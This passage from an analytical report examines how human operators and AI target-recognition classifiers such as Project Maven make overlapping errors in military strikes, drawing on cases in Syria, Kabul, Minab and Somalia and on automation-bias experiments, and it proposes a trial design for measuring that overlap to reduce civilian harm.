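NPR later sued for the military's assessment of the strike and obtained a redacted copy. *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (NPR, 2023) reconstructs the strike from that copy. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had just engaged combatants, then turn towards the compound. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van. At 15 miles an hour on an unlit road, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. The van kept going and the aircraft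 hit it.

The military treated the failure to stop as a sign of hostility. A pilot took a second explosion as proof that the van carried weapons, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. Officials first said that the van had fired at US helicopters, but one of them later wrote in an email that it had not. The investigators apparently never contacted Barakat.

Even if Barakat is right, the software and the people probably didn't misidentify the same object. Maven reportedly detected the van as a vehicle, which was correct. No account shows that the software labelled it hostile. People judged it hostile from where it was heading and what it did after the warning shots. The parts of the assessment that NPR reports attribute the sighting to troops and don't mention Maven, so the claim that the software played a role depends on Manson's reporting.

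If that reporting is correct, Maven contributed to the strike in a way that error rates don't measure. It drew attention to a van that people might otherwise have missed, when they had about a minute to judge it. If operators under such pressure misjudge 5% of the civilian vehicles they look at, a detector that doubles the number of civilian vehicles they look at will double the number they misjudge, even if the detector makes no mistakes.

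### Kabul: people alone

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for a US charity (Hathaway and Khan, 2024, *“Mistakes” in War*). The military had followed the aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours and believed it was carrying explosives, but the containers people had loaded into it held water.

According to Kraus, Maven played no part in this strike, so humans misidentified the ambiguous object without any influence from a classifier. As with the van in Barisha, the military at first said that a second explosion had confirmed its suspicions about the cargo. It later admitted that it had been wrong.

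Watching for longer does not always correct a mistaken identification. The people who watched the Toyota had hours of extra evidence and fitted it to what they already believed. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who led the military's investigation, blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, among other errors. A classifier's label at the start of a long observation could set such a belief, as a false intelligence tip can.

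One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Said's investigation gives some support to this claim, because the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss in real time. Software that finds people quickly might have pointed the child out. It is much less clear whether a classifier would have done better with the car and its cargo. It could have correctly labelled them as a car and some containers, and given no reason to call off the strike.

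### Minab: an outdated record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards uses, and Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published its findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were demanding them, and press accounts in September still referred to an unreleased review. The account below therefore relies on officials and others who spoke to journalists.

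The accounts agree that the information was out of date. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a preliminary military inquiry found that the school building had once been part of the base next door. Officers at US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. No account so far describes a classifier mistaking the school for a military building, or an operator reviewing and confirming such a nomination.

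A later article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. The headline mentions only AI, which greatly overstates what the officials said. If software compiled or ranked targets from the same outdated data, it would have repeated an error already in the record, and nobody would have misidentified anything by eye.

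A faulty record can cause joint errors between judges who have nothing else in common. Suppose that a fraction r of the civilian buildings under review have records that wrongly list them as military, and that everyone who relies on such a record accepts it. On the other buildings, each of n reviewers errs independently with probability e. The probability that all of them take a civilian building for a target is

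r + (1 − r) × eⁿ.

With r = 0.5% and e = 5%, two reviewers both err on about 0.75% of civilian buildings. Adding a third reviewer lowers this rate to 0.51%, but adding more cannot lower it below 0.5%. Halving the number of faulty records would reduce the rate about as much as adding the third reviewer. The calculation is the same whether the reviewers are people, programs or a mix of both.

As in the earlier example of the wrongly listed barracks, someone might have needed more than good eyesight to notice the mistake. The date of the record or recent pictures of children arriving in the morning might have exposed it.

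Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence and that senior officials ignored them for the sake of speed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, officials overrode software that was right, which is the opposite of automation bias, and greater distrust of the software would not have made the strike safer.

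Information can also be correct but attached to the wrong place. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of past incidents, describes a pilot who linked a report of a threat to a location where there were civilians and friendly forces, and attacked it. A classifier that found people there would have been right, but would have seemed to confirm the pilot's mistake.

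### Somalia: more strikes and more deaths

Because so few individual cases are available, some researchers have compared civilian harm before and after the software was introduced. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records of alleged US strikes in Somalia from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Manson dates Maven's introduction there to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the last row adds a simple division.

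| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths.

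That higher rate might be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and a little over one in five of 153 is about 32. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in four.

In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived in Somalia, President Trump designated part of the country an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths even without the software.

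The starting date is also a problem, because the operators in Somalia disconnected Maven at first. They found it useless, and Kraus quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". So for part of the two years after December 2017, Airwars was counting strikes that Maven can't have influenced. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes it nearly impossible to establish the software's role.

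Official admissions are rare and provide little evidence. After the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them, according to Airwars. One of the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) calls al-Rawi the first civilian killed in strikes that the US acknowledged carrying out with AI, but Central Command later said it "did not know" about the AI's part. Without that information, nobody outside the military can tell whether the software nominated the wrong target, or nominated the right one and al-Rawi was nearby.

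Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is fair based on the Somali figures, though they don't show that it increased harm either. The figures don't count false nominations, confirmations or rejections, so we can't use them to tell whether operators caught nearly all of Maven's mistakes or hardly any.

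## Trials of procedures meant to make the operator's errors different from the machine's

In the cases from systems in use, people made errors for different reasons, and a procedure that removes one cause of joint errors may not affect another. Hiding the label "armed person" could help an operator who would be misled by it, but it won't make the hoe easier to distinguish from a weapon. The table groups the main proposals by the cause they address and lists where researchers have tried them.

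| Cause | Procedure | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's influence | Blind judgement first | A simulated drone task, face matching, X-rays, mock criminal cases |
| The machine's influence | Scores hidden until requested | Face matching |
| The machine's influence | Assigned dissent | News classification |
| Shared difficulty | Information the machine lacks | House prices |
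| Shared difficulty | More observers | Infrared target detection, without a machine's nominations |
| Forced answers | A middle or "ask a colleague" option | Mock criminal cases, X-rays |
| Forced answers | A classifier that defers to people | Galaxies, tissue slides |
| Overlap in training | Training on the cases people get wrong | Galaxies, tissue slides |

Only the drone task and the infrared scenes had anything to do with targets, and the drone task was mostly a test of memory.

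### Judging before the machine's answer appears

If operators record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, the machine cannot influence that first judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this procedure with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw a program's answers from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the program's, and could then revise their own. The answer key was the majority view of at least ten other radiologists.

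On findings that experts seldom dispute, the radiologists who saw the program's answers from the start agreed with 41% of its false alarms, and those who judged before seeing them agreed with 36%. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. Judging first had no obvious drawback, since both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image and the group that judged first missed slightly fewer of the findings that the program had correctly flagged. That group changed only 5% of their first answers that differed from the program's.

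People who are less sure of themselves reverse their answers far more often when a machine disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes the only one of these trials that asked people to tell enemies from civilians. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the 135 people tested in a laboratory reversed their answers 58% of the time, and the 423 tested online 67% of the time. Accuracy in those cases was 54% in the laboratory and 41% online, compared with 72% and 65% for first answers.

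Everyone in that trial answered before hearing from the robot, so the trial can't show whether hearing from the robot first would have been worse. Participants also had nothing left on the screen to check their answer against, whereas an operator can look at the man again. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task doesn't model real military procedure. The trial does show that answering before hearing from the robot gives little protection if people can change their answer and don't trust it.

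Mock criminal cases gave a similar result. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged defendants from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI. In the case where the AI contradicted the evidence, 66% of those who judged before seeing its answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. After the first group saw the answer and could revise their verdicts, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where people also judged X-rays before seeing an AI's feedback, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

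The most informative trial used a real face recognition program that was right 92.5% of the time. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. For some pairs, people saw the program's answer with the faces. For others, they answered first, saw the program's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own. The first two rows of the table follow from the published results. The third shows what the results would have been if people's first answers had been final.

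| Procedure | Program's errors rejected | Program's correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program's answer shown with the faces | 72% | 6% |
| Blind answer, change allowed | 62% | 4% |
| Blind answer final | 74% | 11% |

People caught fewer of the program's errors when they were allowed to reconsider their answers. On a yes-or-no question, reconsidering could only lower the number caught, because a person who disagrees with the program when it is wrong must be right, and changing their answer would be a mistake. A person who has made the same error as the program sees no disagreement that would prompt them to reconsider.

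An operator would therefore catch the most false nominations if a blind rejection were final, but would also miss some targets. People's blind answers conflicted with 11% of the program's correct answers, and people fixed more than half of these mistakes when they saw the program's answers. The first column is less certain because it is based on only nine pairs of faces and includes errors in both directions.

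In all of these trials, participants judged every item, whether or not the machine had flagged it. In targeting, an operator who sees only nominated objects knows that the classifier identified each one as a target, even with the label hidden. If 80 of every 100 nominations are correct, any object on the screen is 80% likely to be a target. To lower that to 50%, the system would have to add 60 non-targets to every 100 nominations, giving the operator 60% more objects to judge.

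The display would also have to enforce the order. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that mammogram readers told to read the film first without the program's marks might look at them anyway, perhaps without realising it.

### Hidden scores, warnings and assigned dissent

Hiding only the machine's confidence seems to achieve less. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues always showed 77 people the program's answer, but for half the pairs gave its similarity score only on request. People asked for the score 13% of the time and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it. Hiding the answer itself until people asked for it also made no overall difference. They asked for it on 27% of pairs, presumably those they were unsure about, and then tended to follow it.

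Other ways of making people think first have worked better. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs significantly reduced reliance on an AI's wrong suggestions, compared with designs that only explained the suggestions. In Xu and colleagues' tests with GPT-5-mini, people who answered parts of a question without seeing a model's answers also showed less sign of overreliance.

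Warning operators about AI error is easy but may have little effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI. On the kind of image that the AI got wrong, the error rate was 32% for people who had read a warning, 35% for people who used the AI without a warning, and 4% for people who worked without the AI.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A display that lets operators confirm a classification with one tap but requires a written reason to reject it would therefore discourage them from correcting the classifier's mistakes.

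Some militaries plan to assign people to disagree. In its 2022 *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, the US Department of Defense promised that "red teams", who look for flaws in a plan, would help prevent mistaken target identifications. This is a policy rather than a trial, and in the nearest experiment an AI did the arguing. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had 140 people sort 20 news items into business, entertainment or politics. After each first answer, the AI recommended a category, gave evidence for and against each one, or argued against the person's choice.

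Ma and colleagues tested an AI that was right 65% of the time. People made fewer mistakes on the items it got wrong, but more on the items it got right, when it argued against their answers than when it made a recommendation. The people it argued against were also less accurate overall than people who received evidence on both sides. Ma and colleagues also tested an AI that was right 90% of the time, but it was wrong on only two of the 20 items, too few to show much about its errors.

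Other kinds of challenge have had a similar side effect. In three experiments, *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that always showing a second opinion made people reject more of both the correct and the incorrect advice from an AI. It made no difference whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. This side effect may be avoidable. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), structured discussion of each disagreement with an AI reduced overreliance without making people reject more good advice.

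A reviewer whose job is always to argue "civilian" would challenge only the judgements that could get a civilian killed, an advantage over the AI in Ma and colleagues' experiment. But operators might soon stop listening to someone who raises the same objection every time.

None of these procedures adds information to the image. Where a rifle and a hoe look the same, a blind judgement is still a guess, and a reviewer can argue "hoe" equally well whichever the object is. In the earlier example of 10,000 civilian objects, completely removing the label's influence would only bring the joint errors back down from 182 to 122.

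### New evidence, and why a second operator adds less

Reducing the remaining errors without also sparing more fighters requires information that wasn't in the first image. The dark strip gives a 25% chance that the man has a rifle. To raise that to the 91% threshold calculated earlier, the operator needs evidence that is 30 times as likely if the man has a rifle as if he has a shovel. If each new view were as weak as the first, only three times as likely with a rifle, the operator would need four more, all independent of each other. Successive frames from one camera are not independent, because whatever hides the shovel's blade in one frame probably hides it in the next.

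A single view from a better angle could be enough to identify an ambiguous object. A second pass from the side would probably have helped the radar operators who saw the missile launcher end-on, although See and colleagues didn't test this. A second sensor could also help if different objects are hard to tell apart in its images. For example, a shovel and a rifle that look alike on video might differ in a thermal or radar image.

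Information that the classifier lacks, such as what a man did earlier, might help an operator identify him. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of giving people such information. People estimated house prices with help from a program that used each house's street, city, size and number of rooms. Those who also saw a photograph of each house made more accurate estimates with the program's help than either people or the program made alone. The researchers had told them that the program did not have the photographs. Operators would likewise need to know what information a classifier had not used.

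Designers can also give the machine different information from the operator. Alex Moehring, who worked on the chest X-ray study described earlier, suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI may help people more if it uses information they don't have. Its agreement with them would then add evidence instead of leading them to count the same evidence twice.

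Longer observation is less dependable, and eight hours of it did not prevent the mistake in Kabul. Extra footage might help more if the person watching it didn't know the first conclusion.

A second operator who watches the same video brings no new evidence and tends to find the same objects hard. Take the version of the 10,000-object example in which half of the ambiguous objects are very hard. The classifier and one blind operator both erred on 180 ambiguous objects, and 175 of those were very hard. A second operator who also errs on 70% of very hard objects and 10% of the others would confirm about

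175 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.1 = 123

of the 180 and catch only 57. Now replace this operator with someone who views a different sensor and also errs on 40% of ambiguous objects, but not especially on the ones that are hard to identify on video. This person would confirm 180 × 0.4 = 72 and catch 108.

A second operator can still catch careless errors, as the majority vote did in Weber's infrared tests.

Any additional reviewer with a veto will also reject some real targets. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of fighters and their errors are independent, together they wrongly reject 19%. Two operators watching the same video would reject fewer, because they would often reject the same fighters. Because a second sensor's errors are more independent, adding one spares more civilians than adding a second operator, but it also misses more real targets.

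### Letting the operator or the classifier say "cannot tell"

An operator who has to choose between "confirm" and "reject" may confirm an object that is only probably a target. Adding a third option, "cannot tell", would help if operators used it for objects they would otherwise have confirmed, even though it leads to holding fire, just as "reject" does.

Mock criminal cases suggest that operators might avoid some of a classifier's errors if they could give an intermediate answer. Agudo and colleagues let people rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the case where the AI contradicted the evidence, 58 of the 150 people gave the right answer, 67 chose "medium" and only 25 ended up agreeing with the AI. If the AI had been calling a civilian a target and "medium" had meant holding fire, 83% of people would have held fire, although only 39% were confident enough to say that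 the AI was wrong. Some people probably also chose "medium" when the AI was right, which in targeting would mean letting fighters go.

It is less clear that people abstain on the right cases. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists could mark findings on which they would want a second opinion. They marked about 1%, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen X-rays on which experts disagreed. When radiologists disagreed with the program, those who had judged the X-ray before seeing the program's output were less likely to want a second opinion, so blind judgement might make operators answer "cannot tell" less often.

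As another rough guide, people in the face-matching trial asked for a similarity score on 20% of the pairs that the program got wrong and 12% of those it got right. Counting every request as "cannot tell" would have stopped a fifth of the program's errors, but also about an eighth of its correct answers.

Confidence ratings may be a better signal. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory trial, people who gave in to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept that answer. A system could treat any blind answer below a set confidence level as "cannot tell". None of these studies tested such a rule.

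A classifier can also abstain. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) built programs that either answered alone or consulted a person, with a fixed penalty for each consultation. On photographs of galaxies, one program learned to consult a person more often on the types that were hard for it and less often on an easy type that made up over 70% of the images.

That arrangement saves people work by letting the machine decide the other cases alone. Moehring similarly suggests automating decisions where an AI's confidence is high and giving people the harder ones. In targeting, this would leave the classifier's most confident false nominations unchecked. It would be safer for the classifier to abstain from nominating objects it classifies with low confidence, but then it would miss more fighters.

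### Training the classifier on the cases people get wrong

Engineers usually train a classifier to make as few errors as possible on its own. But if the operator judges without seeing the classifier's output, the joint error rate on non-targets is E[m(x) × h(x)], where m(x) and h(x) are the chances that the classifier and the operator misidentify object x. Each classifier mistake therefore matters in proportion to h(x), and training could weight it accordingly. Strigini and colleagues argued similarly in 2003 that a program especially good at finding the cancers readers miss could be very useful even if it did much worse on most other cancers.

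In the 10,000-object example, suppose that retraining raises the classifier's error rate on easy civilian objects from 1% to 5% and lowers it on ambiguous ones from 30% to 20%. False nominations rise from 390 to 650, so the classifier is clearly worse on its own. But the number that a blind operator would confirm is

450 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.40 = 89,

compared with 122 before. The operator has 260 more false nominations to reject, most of them easy.

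Wilder and colleagues tested training a program to complement pathologists, using 127 slides of lymph node tissue that pathologists had diagnosed under time pressure. About 68% of the pathologists' errors were on 10% of the slides. A program trained in the usual way erred on 29% of those slides, while the one trained to complement the pathologists made no errors on them. However, it made more errors than the usual program on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. The total penalty for errors and consultations fell by 2%.

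Ten percent of 127 slides is about 13, so the perfect score reflects an improvement on roughly four slides. The galaxy task provides better evidence because it has 4,000 test images. The training cut total loss on that task by an average of 39% for the simplest model and about 9% for larger ones. However, the answer key was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

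The benefit was greater for models too simple to learn the whole task. On the tissue slides, it was also greater when missing a cancer counted as twice as bad as a false alarm. In targeting, too, one kind of error is much worse than the other, but the benefit may be smaller with a large modern classifier. The pathologists and volunteers never saw the program's answers, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit would remain if those answers influenced their judgments.

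To train a targeting classifier this way, engineers would need a large set of objects with both reliable identifications and operators' blind judgements. Even then, where a rifle and a hoe look the same in the image, the classifier could make fewer false nominations only by nominating fewer such objects overall, including fighters.

### The risks of delay

Waiting can also get people killed. A mortar crew that an operator does not strike may go on to shell soldiers or a village, and a fighter who is alone in a field may be in a crowded market an hour later. While a drone circles for another angle, its operator isn't using it to watch over anyone else.

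These risks are a stronger objection to some procedures than to others. Judging first took the veterinary radiologists no extra time, although they had about three minutes per image and an operator may have seconds. Getting a view from another angle might take minutes, and finding out where a man came from might take hours. Delay is a disadvantage only when the operator would otherwise have confirmed the target. If the operator would otherwise have rejected the nomination, waiting preserves the chance of identifying a real fighter.

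Suppose an operator is about to confirm 100 nominations, 90 of them fighters and 10 civilians, and waiting for a second view would spare five civilians. If killing a civilian is ten times as bad as letting a fighter go, waiting is worthwhile if fewer than 50 fighters escape. If each escape is as bad as a civilian death, because the fighter is about to kill someone, waiting is worthwhile only if fewer than five escape. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a planned strike than for soldiers under fire.

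But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical decisions in pathology, found signs that people gave an AI's advice more weight under time pressure. Operators may therefore rely most heavily on the label for the nominations that leave the least time for these precautions.

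## How a trial would measure the overlap between operator and classifier errors

To measure the overlap, testers need three sets of answers about the same objects: the classifier's, those of operators who don't see the classifier's answers, and those of operators who do. The 1997 study of radar images collected something close to this, but the overlap can't be calculated from its published averages. The trial below is one way to collect all three sets.

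### Listing the objects and running the classifier

The testers first list the objects and sort them into classes by kind and degree of ambiguity. The kinds might be partly hidden people, people carrying tools, and civilian vehicles that resemble military ones. The testers should measure the degree before anyone judges the image, using features such as the share of the body that is hidden or the number of pixels across the tool. If they called an object ambiguous because operators had misjudged it, the finding that operators do badly on ambiguous objects would be circular.

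The list also needs real targets that resemble the civilian objects, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every false nomination. The testers should place each object themselves so that they know what it is. A small pilot with other operators should then confirm that the confusers mislead some people, which the cargo truck in the radar trial did not.

A trial should count fifty frames of one man with a hoe as one object, because they are closer to one test than to fifty. Shi and colleagues took a similar precaution when they divided their questions into training and test sets, keeping questions from shared content in the same set.

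With a fixed list, the testers also know how many non-targets there are. Turner's scoring method used a raw count of false alarms, which suits video of open country because such video has no fixed number of non-targets. But calculating an error correlation requires a record of whether each judge got each non-target right or wrong.

The testers then run the classifier on every object, at the threshold it would have in use, and record its outputs. They have to use its real errors, since randomly assigned ones would make the catch rate look too high.

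### Two groups of operators

Next, the testers assign operators at random to a blind group and an aided group. The blind group judges every object on the list, whether or not the classifier nominated it, without seeing the classifier's answers. The aided group judges only the objects the classifier nominated, with the box, the label and any score on the screen. Both groups have the same training, image quality and time limit. Turner argued in 1995 that researchers must know how well people do alone before they can measure what a target recogniser adds.

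The table shows the expected results of such a trial in the example of 10,000 civilian objects if the label raised operators' error rate on ambiguous nominations from 40% to 60%.

| Share of objects that operators take for targets | Easy | Ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group, all civilian objects | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Blind group, false nominations only | 2% | 40% | 31% |
| Aided group, false nominations only | 2% | 60% | 47% |

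The blind group misidentifies 5.8% of all civilian objects but 31% of those that the classifier falsely nominated. These operators never saw the classifier's answers, so the increase measures the difficulty that operators and the classifier share. The aided group misidentifies 47% of the same objects, so the additional 16 percentage points measure the classifier's influence.

Knowing the size of each part helps in choosing a remedy, because hiding the label until the operator has judged the object could reduce only the 16 points.

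The blind group also helps separate two explanations from the theory section, where a biased operator and a core of very hard objects both produced 180 joint errors on ambiguous objects. Strigini and colleagues thought that only a more detailed analysis of the data, perhaps from a larger trial, could separate such explanations, and that this might not be feasible. A blind group makes it much easier. If the label biases operators, blind operators err on 40% of the ambiguous false nominations and aided operators on 60%. If the class contains a core of very hard objects and the label has no effect, both groups err on 60%.

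The difference between the groups includes more than the effect of the label. Aided operators also know that every object they see is a nomination, which could itself make them more likely to confirm. Operators in the field would know this too, so the full difference is the right figure for predicting performance. To isolate the label's effect, the testers could show a third group the same nominations without the labels.

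An operator who judges the same object both blind and aided may remember it from the first time. Even with few operators, it would be safer for each to judge half the objects blind and the other half aided, with the halves swapped for other operators. Each operator should judge the blind half first, so that what they learn about the classifier's tendencies doesn't affect their blind judgments.

### What to report

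An overall catch rate depends heavily on which objects the testers happened to include. Take blind operators who catch 98% of easy false nominations and 60% of ambiguous ones. If nine in ten of the false nominations in a trial are easy, the overall catch rate is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 ≈ 94%.

If nine in ten of the classifier's false nominations are of ambiguous objects, operators reject 64% of all false nominations. With a smaller share of ambiguous objects in the trial, a manufacturer could report 94% for the same system, even though its operators confirm two in five of its false nominations of ambiguous objects.

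The report should therefore give each group's catch rate in each class and the share of real targets that each group rejected. It should also compare the number of joint errors with the number expected if operator and classifier errors were independent. Shi and colleagues call the difference excess joint error. In the example, the blind group has 122 joint errors, compared with an expected 23.

Testers should repeat that comparison within each class. If operator and classifier errors were independent among the 1,000 ambiguous objects, we would expect 120 joint errors, which is the number observed in the example. The division into easy and ambiguous objects therefore accounts for all the shared difficulty in the example. If the blind group had made 180 joint errors on the ambiguous objects, the testers would know that the class mixed harder and easier objects and needed splitting.

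A trial should report an interval for the error correlation φ, because the estimate depends on a small number of joint errors. A trial with about 1,280 civilian objects in the same proportions, each judged once, would produce on average 50 classifier errors and 74 operator errors, including 16 objects that both misidentified. Its estimate of φ would be about 0.22, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.11 to 0.32. At the given error rates, that interval corresponds to 72 to 167 joint errors per 10,000 objects.

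Testers can obtain such an interval by recalculating φ on repeated random samples of the objects. Shi and colleagues resampled their questions this way when they measured people's accuracy separately on the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. Resampling the questions accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of people, so a trial with only a dozen operators should resample the operators as well. It should also score operators individually, because a majority vote of three removes some careless errors that a single operator would make in the field.

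### How many objects, and how many operators

False nominations are rare, so the list of objects has to be long. At a rate of 3.9%, a trial needs

50 / 0.039 ≈ 1,280

civilian objects to produce 50 of them. About 38 would be ambiguous. If operators caught 60% of those 38, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 points either way, too wide to tell a fairly good check from a coin toss.

The trial can measure the overlap more precisely with the same number of objects if more of them are ambiguous. If all 1,280 were ambiguous, the classifier would falsely nominate about 384. Collecting 50 false nominations of easy objects would take 5,000 easy objects, but a rough estimate of how often operators confirm those nominations is enough. If blind operators confirmed 10% of them instead of 2%, joint errors would rise by only about 7 per 10,000 civilian objects.

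A trial gains more precision from adding objects than from having more operators judge the same ones. Suppose the ambiguous class contains the core of very hard objects described earlier, and a trial has 50 false nominations from that class. With one blind judgement of each, the margin of error on the catch rate is about 14 points. If ten equally skilled operators judge the same 50, the margin falls to about 7 points, but even a thousand operators could not get it much below 6, because the testers still would not know whether another 50 objects would be harder. Spreading the ten operators' 500 judgements over 500 different false nominations would give a margin of about 4 points.

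More operators do help measure the machine's influence, because both groups judge the same objects and much of the chance variation from the choice of objects cancels out. With one judgement per group on each of 38 ambiguous false nominations, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 22 points, so the trial could easily miss the 20-point effect in the table. Ten operators per group would cut the margin to about 7 points if the objects were equally hard and the operators equally skilled. Real operators vary, which is another reason to have more than a few in each group.

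A trial may also find no joint errors at all. If the true rate on ambiguous civilian objects were 5%, the chance of seeing none in 59 would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

If the operator and classifier never misidentify the same object in a trial of 59 ambiguous objects, the result supports a joint error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. But a 5% rate would still mean 50 joint errors for every 1,000 ambiguous civilians or vehicles. Supporting a rate below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 objects without a joint error.

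The 59 objects would also provide limited evidence about the operator, because the classifier would falsely nominate only about 18 of them. An operator who rejected all 18 would show a catch rate above roughly 85%. To support a catch rate above 95%, the operator would have to reject 59 false nominations out of 59, and producing that many would take about 200 ambiguous objects.

### From the trial to the field

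An operator and classifier will make more joint errors in a trial with extra ambiguous objects than they would where such objects are less common. Strigini and colleagues faced this problem with breast X-rays. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a trial has to include a much higher proportion of cancer cases to finish in a reasonable time. They dealt with this by measuring the failure rate in each class of case and then weighting the classes by how common they are in the field.

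In their invented figures, a reader with the program's help misses 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones. If 20% of the cancers in the trial are difficult, the overall failure rate is

0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 ≈ 23.5%.

If only 10% are difficult in the field, it is

0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 ≈ 18.9%.

Neither the reader nor the program has improved.

In targeting, the field may well be harder than the trial. Suppose that a trial matches the 10,000-object example, with 10% of civilian objects ambiguous, and the military then uses the system in farming country at harvest time, where 30% are. Joint errors with a blind operator rise from about 122 to

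7,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 3,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 361.

Joint errors roughly triple, but the overall catch rate falls only from 69% to 63%, and φ rises only from 0.22 to 0.23, so someone tracking just those two figures would miss the increase. It can be predicted from the separate rates for easy and ambiguous objects.

Reweighting works only if the objects within a class are about as hard in the field as in the trial. Strigini and colleagues would put two cases in the same class only if they were alike in everything that significantly affects their difficulty for both the person and the program. In the version of the example with a core of very hard objects, the core makes up half of the ambiguous objects, and 1,000 ambiguous objects produce 180 joint errors. If the core made up 80% of the ambiguous objects in the field, 1,000 would produce 282 joint errors, but reweighting by "ambiguous" alone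 would still predict 180.

People may also behave differently when the mix of cases changes. Strigini and colleagues warn that a large enough change in how common cancers are could alter readers' error rates. Operators who saw ambiguous objects all day might grow more suspicious of the classifier or get used to confirming doubtful cases. Testers could check this by giving some aided operators a list with few ambiguous objects and others a list with many, then comparing their catch rates within each class.

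### What official guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems and focuses on classifiers and other programs that learn from labelled examples. It requires a test strategy to include measures such as the model's accuracy, precision and recall, and a plan for evaluating how people and the machine work together. Testers must also evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected system behaviour. The manual doesn't mention joint errors or require a group that judges blind.

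None of the required measures shows how much operator and classifier errors overlap. Precision is the share of the classifier's nominations that are correct. At 80% precision, 20 nominations in 100 are false, but the figure doesn't show how many of those 20 an operator would confirm. An evaluation of users could come closer by measuring the overall rate at which operators catch false nominations. But testers could meet that requirement by testing only operators who see the classifier's label, and they would then not know how many of the missed errors were due to the label.

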